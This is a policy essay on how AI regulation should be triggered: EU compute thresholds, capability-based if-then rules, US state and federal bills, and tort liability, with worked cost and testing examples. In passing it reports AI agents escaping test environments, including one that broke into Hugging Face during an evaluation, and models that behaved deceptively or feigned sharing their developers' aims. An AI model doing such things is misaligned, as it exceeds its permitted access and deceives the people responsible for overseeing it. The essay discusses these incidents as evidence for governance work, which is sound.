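Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, though evidence about the model can overturn this presumption. *Recital 111* defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it counts computation for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as pre-training. Because the threshold stays fixed as the most advanced models improve, a model just above 10^25 may be far behind them and still fall under the presumption.

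A model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know this one to three weeks before the main training begins, so the provider can notify the Commission before the model exists. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

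*Article 52* lets a provider challenge the classification in its notification. The provider must show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. A test result can therefore release a model from the extra duties, but the provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties stay if the Commission finds its arguments too weak.

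The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's autonomy and scalability, the tools it can use, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The criteria also cover matters other than capability, such as the quality and size of the training data and the number of users. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which partly answers the objection that compute ignores deployment. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

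The Commission could designate a small but dangerous model, provided that it finds out about the model. The provider has to notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, but below the compute threshold no single number determines when that duty begins.

### Has the Commission moved the line?

Under the Act, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. That November, the Commission proposed a package of amendments to its digital laws. According to Euronews (2025), the technology lobby group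 CCIA complained that the package left the "outdated compute threshold" unchanged.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^26, with reviews twice a year, to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The higher threshold would narrow the focus only temporarily. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months (log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years), after which roughly as many models would exceed the new threshold as had exceeded the old one.

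It is unclear whether the compute threshold should rise. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let smaller training runs reach the same capability. Limited staff at the regulator and better defences in society are reasons to raise it. The choice depends on the rule's purpose. A regulator who wants early warning of new capabilities needs a threshold that rises with the largest models. Covering every model above a fixed level of capability would require lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

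Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It does not appear to have changed the threshold. In late November its website still gave 10^25, in a version of the Act consolidated to 27 July. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentioned the first enforcement actions but no change to the threshold.

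The delay came even though an internal Commission note from early 2026 made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria, which matter most for models that the threshold misses. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. By September, Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel expected hundreds within a few years, according to *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, an article from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Ball's worry about path dependence therefore applies even to a law with a built-in power of revision, if the regulator is slow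 to use it.

### The charge of speculation

Critics say that anticipatory rules turn speculation into law. The strength of this objection depends on what the rule costs. Suppose a duty costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a danger is real, and the probability that it is real is p. The duty is worth imposing if pL is greater than C. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a reliable estimate of p for a catastrophe. If C is small and L is very large, the duty is worthwhile even at the low end of the range that experts defend, so no precise estimate is needed. The objection is much stronger against a ban on a useful model, because C is large and the decision depends heavily on p.

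Casper and colleagues argue that the costs of their proposals are low. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the more burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. If a compute threshold for registration is badly placed, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a cost that Casper and colleagues consider "practically negligible". This argument is convincing for registration but less so for the EU's full set of duties. Those duties include reducing risks, securing the model and disclosing information, and they can apply to a company that has spent only about $7 million on computing.

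Some developers also fear that disclosure will lead to restrictions or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but reply that policymakers would then be acting on what the disclosures had revealed. Someone who wants law to follow evidence has little reason to object to that. Disclosure can also weaken the case for restrictions if tests repeatedly fail to find a feared capability.

The Commission has begun to use its powers in this way. By 1 September 2026 it had sent requests for information to about 30 AI companies. After AI agents escaped their test environments, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their safety practices. It did not first have to show that anyone had suffered damage. Full answers would also help sceptics judge how serious the incidents were.

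## The case for rules that take effect when a test shows a capability

Conditional rules set out in advance what must happen if a model becomes dangerous, so a regulator doesn't have to decide after finding out. The costly duties apply only once a test shows a dangerous capability, so people who want evidence before regulation get it. The rules also give people who want to act early a law that is ready before the danger.

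In a passage of their 2024 statement that Transformer quoted, Bommasani and colleagues called for something like this, a "blueprint" that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible policy responses. The conditions could be the capabilities of particular models or demonstrated harms. In the same month, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by the policy researcher Holden Karnofsky, described a similar idea: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. Karnofsky thought that even the most powerful models of the time could not yet cause an international catastrophe, but that this might change quickly.

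One of his examples is a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Its developer could release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

### What waiting for the test saves

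Until a model crosses a capability threshold, a developer only needs to have a plan and test its models regularly. If the dangerous capability never appears, development carries on as before, which is why Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic".

A little algebra shows how far that is true. Suppose the safeguards cost C, testing costs T, and the capability has a probability q of appearing in the next generation of models. A law that always requires the safeguards costs C. A conditional rule costs T + qC, plus any losses when it fails. It can fail because the test misses the capability or because the safeguards come too late. If that happens with probability m once the capability exists, and the resulting loss is L, the expected total is T + qC + qmL. The conditional rule is cheaper when

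T + qmL < (1 − q)C.

In an invented example, safeguards cost $100 million, tests cost $5 million, and q and m are each 10%. If a failure would cost $1 billion, the left side is $15 million and the right side is $90 million, so waiting for the test is much cheaper. If a failure would cost $10 billion, the left side rises to $105 million, and requiring the safeguards from the start is slightly cheaper.

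People who disagree about q can therefore often support the same conditional rule, but only if they think the tests are good and the possible loss is limited. Someone who expects an irreversible catastrophe will want some safeguards in place before any test result. Choosing a conditional rule still requires a forecast, though an easier one than estimating the probability of extinction.

### From a proposal to company policy

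Companies took up the idea before legislatures did. According to Transformer, its pioneers were METR (a research group that evaluates AI models), the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government. By October 2024, after pressure from the British and South Korean governments, almost all the major AI companies had promised to write such commitments.

That December, Karnofsky (2024) described six possible future AI capabilities that could justify preparations and promises in advance, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Six days later, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* (2024), he argued that AI risk management should develop the way AI products do, which are released early and then improved repeatedly. On this view, a rough threshold now is better than a perfect one in five years. That is sensible advice for a company,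 which can revise its policy quickly, but it is harder for a legislature to follow, as the European Union's unchanged compute threshold suggests.

The developers' current safety frameworks are the result. OpenAI's includes the "Critical" level for cyber capability, and Anthropic's has thresholds for help with weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. These documents are still company policies, but legislators now borrow from them.

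### The parts of a conditional rule

A rule that says only "if capability X, then safeguard Y" leaves out most of what a lawyer would need. A workable rule has at least seven parts, which the table sets out using an invented rule about cyberattacks.

| Part | What the drafter has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which ability matters | Taking over a well-defended company network without human help |
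| Test | How testers look for it | 30 attempts on simulated networks with active defenders and the model's safeguards switched off |
| Threshold | Which result triggers the duty | At least 3 complete takeovers |
| Margin | Which lower result counts as a warning | 1 or 2 complete takeovers |
| Safeguard | What the developer must then do | Block requests for attacks, limit full access to vetted security teams, and protect the weights from theft |
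| Deadline | When the safeguard must be in place | Before anyone uses the model outside the test environment |
| Decision-maker | Who declares that the model has crossed the threshold | The regulator, after a report by an independent tester, with a right of appeal |

Suppose a developer submits a model and the testers record two takeovers. That result is below the threshold, so the developer doesn't yet need the full safeguards. But it is within the margin, so the regulator orders a second, larger round of tests and the developer starts preparing the safeguards. If the second round puts the model over the threshold, the developer can't let anyone use it outside the test environment until the safeguards work.

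The rule includes a margin because a small test can easily give the wrong result. Assume that the attempts are independent and that the model's true success rate is 10%, equal to the threshold of 3 in 30. The chance of seeing fewer than three takeovers is then about 41%, so a rule without a margin would often miss this model. The chance of seeing none is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so a warning triggered by a single takeover would catch nearly all such models. The warning would also produce false alarms, since a much weaker model, with a true rate of 1%, would produce at least one takeover in about 26% of tests, although it would reach three in only 0.3%. This is a good reason to attach a less burdensome response to the margin and keep the more burdensome one for the threshold.

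A test-based rule also needs a safety margin, and the size of that margin depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve. If a regulator tests a developer's best model every three months and the safeguards take two months to build, the developer could make five months of progress before the safeguards are ready. AISI's later estimate is that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would slightly more than double in that time. If the danger begins at tasks that take a human expert 20 hours, the warning should come at about 10 hours. Under AISI's earlier estimate of a doubling every 8 months, a warning at 13 hours would have been enough.

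The description of the capability can matter as much as the numbers. Under the rule in the table, AISI's ten attempts with Claude Mythos Preview would not have counted, because the simulated network had no active defenders. If the drafter had written "a company network" instead, the three successes in those ten attempts would have been a strong reason to act.

Many rules set the deadline at public release, which can be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during one of its own evaluations, an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved. A rule that didn't require safeguards until release would not yet have applied to that model.

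### Acting when nobody can rule a capability out

Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for its earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It therefore applied the stronger safeguards, although it had not established that Opus 4 had this capability. OpenAI later faced similar uncertainty with GPT-6 Astra.

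Showing that a model lacks a capability takes much more testing than showing that it has one. At the usual 95% confidence level, testers who see no successes in 30 attempts can rule out only true success rates above about 10%. To rule out rates above 1%, they need about 300 attempts with no successes. With AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, testing for one capability could take up to 30 billion tokens. As models get better, the tests also tend to produce near misses, so a developer who has to rule out a capability may end up adopting the safeguards for almost every new model.

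That can still be a reasonable outcome when the safeguards impose only a small burden. Most users of Opus 4 had no interest in weapons and could use the model for their ordinary work. If Anthropic was wrong about the risk, it spent money on unnecessary filters and security, and the model refused some legitimate researchers' questions.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress covers a speed-up in AI development that the company either observes or expects. In November 2026, Anthropic said in its amended S-1, a filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

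More testing could in principle have settled the doubt about Opus 4, because the model existed, but no test can settle what a future model will do. In this case Anthropic's framework produced an anticipatory decision, although its rules look conditional. A company is free to bind itself based on its own forecast, but if a government wanted to impose the same duty, the company could fairly ask how the government made its forecast and how often such forecasts had been right.

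### How state laws make frameworks binding

A voluntary threshold is only useful if the company respects it. In 2024, Transformer described three positions on enforcement. Some people wanted companies' commitments to stay voluntary. Others wanted governments to require companies to write their own commitments and keep them, as SB 1047 would have done. A third group wanted governments to both write and enforce the commitments.

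American states have mostly chosen the second approach. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to *United States*, a survey of the emerging requirements by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law about internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The states have passed these laws despite what CSIS describes as active federal opposition to their attempts to regulate frontier AI.

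These laws turn a company's promise into a legal duty. Suppose a developer's framework requires strong security for any model that can take over a defended network. If the developer's own tests show that a model can do this, and the developer releases it with weak security, the state can bring a case by comparing what the company did with what it had published. That is much easier than having to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt.

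But the duty is only as strict as the developer's own framework, because none of the state laws sets a capability threshold that every developer must respect. A developer that promises more than its competitors takes on more legal risk, so a careful lawyer might advise it to replace "we will not release the model" with "we will consider further measures". Publication limits this to some extent, since customers and journalists can see the change.

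### When the federal government could step in

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what has to happen before the government acts.

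Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the developer of an advanced model to get a licence before releasing it. Independent verification organizations (licensed private bodies that assess developers) would supply the evidence. The planned release would trigger the requirement, so the government would not have to discover a danger first. Test results would affect whether the developer got the licence.

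Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, and published a section-by-section summary of a revised version in November. The revised version would set no binding federal safety standards. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that developers of the most powerful models would face continuous assessment if they had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. On-site assessors would judge whether the company's controls were adequate for each type of catastrophic risk, and could recommend fixes. If the company's response fell short and the problem persisted, the Commerce Department could, after notice and a hearing, order it to act.

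This procedure is fair to developers, but it has several stages, and a model can spread while the parties prepare for the hearing. Like a compute threshold, its spending test could also let a smaller company with a dangerous model avoid continuous assessment.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to the rule in the table. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency power would apply when a model poses what Jacobs calls a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,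 2026). The draft also has a liability clause for unintended actions by models.

Anthropic has written its own draft bill, whose threshold of 10^25 operations David Sacks attacked in October. The bill would let the government intervene if there were an imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.

| Proposal | What would let the government intervene | What it would depend on |
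|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | The developer's ability to win approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A developer fails to fix a weakness that assessors found | The quality of the developer's controls |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model falls short of government standards, seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a serious and immediate danger | Test results and the government's judgement of the danger |
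| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A prediction of harm |

The numbers in Anthropic's trigger measure harm, such as deaths, while evaluations measure capability. Suppose a test shows that a model can take over a hospital's network. To prove an imminent risk of 50 deaths, the government must also show that someone is likely to use the model this way, that the safeguards would fail, and that the hospital could not keep its patients safe without computers. Each step is open to challenge in court. The trigger also sets the size of the harm but not its probability, so a judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance of 50 deaths is enough.

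The July version of the FRONTIER Act had the same difficulty. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which does little to clarify the term. These tests suit an emergency, when an official has to act on incomplete information, but they are too demanding for routine oversight. A model might be far more dangerous than its predecessors for months before anyone could call the danger imminent.

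A trigger can also fail to cover the event that inspired it. Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. But it covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

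The SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A model with otherwise acceptable capabilities could then break the rules by arriving too soon after the last one. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research by combining this power with its power to require human oversight. The revised FRONTIER Act takes a milder approach. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors.

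A limit on growth would be hard to measure. AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months would far exceed a limit of one every 8 months, but that estimate describes the best models from the whole industry. CAISI would need a separate series of test results for each developer, and most developers release only a few major models a year. A company could also put less effort into testing one model, making the next increase look larger or smaller than it was.

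Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power would be available almost immediately. At AISI's two estimated rates, the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own would become about 5 or 14 times longer in 18 months. Any threshold Congress wrote into the statute today could therefore be out of date before it applied. Drafting can be faster. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* observes that the July FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a House bill in only seven weeks.

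### Who should set the thresholds

Developers set the thresholds in their own frameworks and can change them. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a condition protects a company from being the only careful one, but it also means that one careless company can lead others to loosen their rules. Transformer had already cited reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as evidence that companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises that nobody enforces.

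The federal government still relies on such promises. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, as voluntary, and says Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments.

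Another version of the objection is that everyone's thresholds drift, including the public's. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment people might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development continued. The post argues that companies should act as if they had made the commitment and pause now. Nobody broke a promise, since none had been made, but the example shows why it is useful to write thresholds down early, before people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But if models crossed an imagined threshold and no catastrophe followed, the threshold may have been in the wrong place, and a law that contained it would have stopped a lot of useful work.

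In 2024, Transformer opposed writing particular thresholds into law, roughly because experts did not know which capabilities to look for, how to test for them, or which safeguards would work. That argument has since weakened for cyberattacks, because AISI and others have tested several generations of models on the same kinds of task. It is still fairly strong for the loss of human control over AI.

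California may try government thresholds first. In November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations under which the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline safety standards, as reported in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed independent verification organizations would turn the standards into test procedures. This division of work is sensible because the harms that matter change slowly enough for the legislature to decide on them, while specialists can revise the tests and scores as models improve. But the specialists would make some important choices, such as how many successful attacks are too many, with less public debate than a statute gets.

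The recommendations also include a power to halt a model immediately. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it.

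Some developers now support thresholds they would not control. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a federal law that would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he also suggested companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has a stake in such a law because it would have to comply but may also be better prepared than its competitors.

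Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Every conditional rule assumes that an adequate safeguard exists or that someone can build one in time. Filters and restricted access are at least plausible safeguards for a model that helps with cyberattacks, but nobody has yet shown what would be enough for a model that could escape human control. If a rule requires an adequate safeguard and none exists, the rule in effect bans any model that crosses the threshold, so lawmakers should decide in advance whether they are willing to enforce that ban.

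## The case for liability after harm, and how test results count in court

Supporters of the liability-first view would let each developer choose its own tests and safeguards and rely on courts to award damages after harm. Much of the law for this already exists, because tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, applies to a new technology as soon as it appears. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to be the main law governing AI development in the United States until stronger regulation arrives.

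Companies profit from the frontier models they build even though third parties bear much of the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability addresses this problem directly, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The developer also knows more about its model than any legislator does, and it can add a safeguard as soon as it learns of a danger.

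Liability after harm doesn't require lawmakers to write a forecast into law. By the time a court hears a case, a specific person has been injured, and the judge can decide who should pay without knowing the probability of human extinction. If the feared harm never happens, the developer pays no damages. The developer still has to estimate its own risks, and it bears the cost if it gets them wrong. Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, grants that people who hope liability will start a "race to the top" on safety have a point.

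Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disagrees with Gabriel Weil about how much to rely on liability. With Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, he argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. He also wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a guide for developers and policymakers, with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. It covers models that inflict large-scale harm and models that people use to inflict it. The two situations call for different tests. If a criminal misused the model, a court will want to know what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked. If the model caused harm without anyone asking it to, evidence about its propensities is more useful.

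### What a test can prove in a negligence case

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current US law, according to Ramakrishnan. The plaintiff has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

Test results rarely decide whether a company owes a duty of care. A company generally owes one to anyone it puts at risk of physical injury, but it owes one for purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If criminals use a coding agent to empty bank accounts, the bank could therefore lose its case against the developer before the judge looks at any evaluations. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

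Courts also sometimes excuse a defendant from responsibility for other people's crimes, but less readily when the harm was severe and easy to foresee. In a 2008 case, Florida's Supreme Court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. By analogy, if thieves stole a model's weights and used the model to help make a weapon, earlier tests showing that it could do so would make it harder for the developer to argue that it owed the victims no duty of care.

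Evaluations matter most when a court decides whether the developer was careful enough. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, it is careless to omit a precaution that would have cost less than the loss it would have prevented on average. A lawmaker can make the same comparison when deciding whether to impose a duty. A capability evaluation is evidence about the probability of harm, and a second evaluation with a safeguard switched on is evidence about how much that safeguard would have reduced it.

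Either side can also use a pre-release test result to argue about what the developer could have foreseen. A clean result helps the defence, but the plaintiff can reply that the test was too easy or too unlike ordinary use.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove. If the developer's only mistake was to skip a test, the plaintiff has to show that the test would have exposed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Weil argues that this will often be impossible with models whose workings nobody can trace, and that courts should therefore stop requiring proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long relaxed the rules when strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. In the Zuchowicz case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act was negligent because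 it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the act caused the accident.

With AI, better evidence is sometimes available, because an expert can run the missing test on the same model years later if the developer has kept a copy. The expert would have to use methods from the time of release, since newer tools might reveal a fault that no reasonable company could have found then.

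Ramakrishnan would also let a plaintiff take a case to the jury with only the model's behaviour as evidence if the model had plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The plaintiff would not need an expert to explain the developer's procedures. Such experts may be hard to find because many independent evaluators used to work for the big AI companies and still depend on them for access to models. The developer could then use its test records to show that it had taken reasonable care.

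### Defective products

Companies that sell or distribute products are also subject to product liability law. US courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service, though several recent rulings have treated apps and platforms as products.

A plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective often has to show that a safer design was feasible. A paired test can show this well. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 80 of 1,000 simulated conversations, but in only 4 when the developer adds a filter. That is good evidence for the plaintiff, unless the developer can show that the filter would also have blocked many harmless conversations. Some courts ask instead whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. A developer's internal scores matter less in those courts, because consumers have never seen them. In a claim that the developer failed to warn its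 users, a bad test result that the developer didn't disclose may be the most damaging evidence.

Lawyers often call product liability "strict", but Ramakrishnan points out that many design cases compare risks and benefits in a way that is close to negligence. Product liability also covers only products that have been sold or distributed. It would not apply to a model stolen from the developer or to an unreleased agent that broke out of the developer's test environment, although negligence could apply to both.

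### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for any damage it causes, even if he was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives this example along with a neighbour's pet tiger, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI in much the same way. This rule, called strict liability, traditionally covers "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when done carefully. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published model legislation on this basis, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, which would limit strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models.

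Under such a rule, a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly. Evaluations would still help establish whether the rule applied, whether the model caused the harm, and whether the developer's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

Drawing the boundary would be difficult. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. They pose different levels of risk, with no natural line between them. A legislature could set a capability threshold, but the threshold would need the same upkeep as any conditional rule. Courts also consider whether an activity is common. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted in April 2026 that openly available Chinese models would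 match his company's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. If he is right, a court may find it hard to call the capability abnormal, even if it is still dangerous.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law covers the decision to release a model. Weil says that negligence law concerns precautions, so it can't help when a model causes harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan adds that he has found no case in which an AI developer defended its model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have claimed instead that they took reasonable precautions. That choice reflects what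 their lawyers think will persuade a jury, but few courts have yet ruled on the question.

His main objection to strict liability is that it counts the harm a model does to strangers and ignores the good. A freely available model that finds software flaws may help a few criminals and a much larger number of defenders. Its developer would pay for the criminals' attacks but could not charge most of the defenders for their safety, so it might keep a useful model off the market. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophic harm. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) call for different liability rules for different uses and harms, and this objection is one reason to prefer their approach.

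### When it pays not to know

Liability can discourage the testing that courts need. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss, and a safe one has no chance of causing it. A safeguard that would prevent the loss costs $2 million.

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss, the expected loss without a test is 0.1 × 0.01 × $500 million, or $0.5 million. A $2 million safeguard therefore looks unnecessary. A test costing $0.1 million would show whether the model is dangerous. If it is, the expected loss rises to $5 million and the safeguard is worth buying.

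Testing therefore costs $0.1 million plus a 10% chance of having to spend $2 million, or $0.3 million on average. Not testing costs society $0.5 million on average, so the test is worth running. The liability rule determines whether the developer has any reason to run it.

| | Average cost without the test | Average cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
| To the developer, under negligence with no duty to test | $0 | $0.3 million |
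| To the developer, under negligence with a duty to test | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
| To the developer, under strict liability | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |

If there is no duty to test, the court compares the $2 million safeguard with the risk as the developer understood it. A developer that never tested the model faced an expected loss of only $0.5 million, so it acted reasonably in leaving the safeguard out and owes nothing even if the loss occurs. Testing would cost it $0.3 million on average, so it is better off not testing, and the victims bear the risk.

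A duty to test changes this because the court also asks whether skipping the test was careless. The test and any safeguard it leads to cost $0.3 million on average and prevent an expected loss of $0.5 million, so a reasonable company would have run the test. Strict liability creates the same incentive without requiring a court to decide which tests a reasonable company runs, which is an advantage while standards are unsettled. *The case for AI liability* (Weil 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who thought it unsound to rely on existing tort law while AI norms were still so new.

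An imperfect test can still be worth running. If it catches a fraction s of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, the average cost to society in millions of dollars is 0.1 + 0.2s + 0.5(1 − s), or 0.6 − 0.3s. This is less than 0.5 whenever the test catches more than a third of dangerous models. False alarms are more of a problem. Even a test that caught every dangerous model would not be worth running if it flagged more than about 11% of safe ones, because the developer would spend too much on unnecessary safeguards.

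Real developers have further reasons to avoid testing. Ramakrishnan notes that test records can help a plaintiff prove causation and can show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase damages and evidence of causation would become even more valuable to plaintiffs.

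He suggests that legislatures could make a developer that lost a case pay extra damages if it had not looked for the harm and disclosed it, or had not employed competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to employ such evaluators. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety documentation modelled partly on that used in nuclear energy and aviation software, because AI companies reveal so little about their safety measures and tests that it is hard to establish who is liable after harm.

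### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as passing a prescribed evaluation. This gives developers certainty, and a test record that might otherwise be used to sue them becomes a defence in court. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that participants in an expert discussion included safe harbours among six proposed tools for governing AI.

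A weak test could give a developer strong protection from liability. Suppose the prescribed test in the $500 million example catches only one dangerous model in five. A developer that runs it and acts on the result still gets complete immunity. On average, the developer spends $0.14 million and the public bears an expected loss of $0.4 million. The total, $0.54 million, is worse than with no testing at all. A perfect test would reduce the total to $0.3 million, but the developer would pay all of it, so the developer has no reason to look for a better test than the official one.

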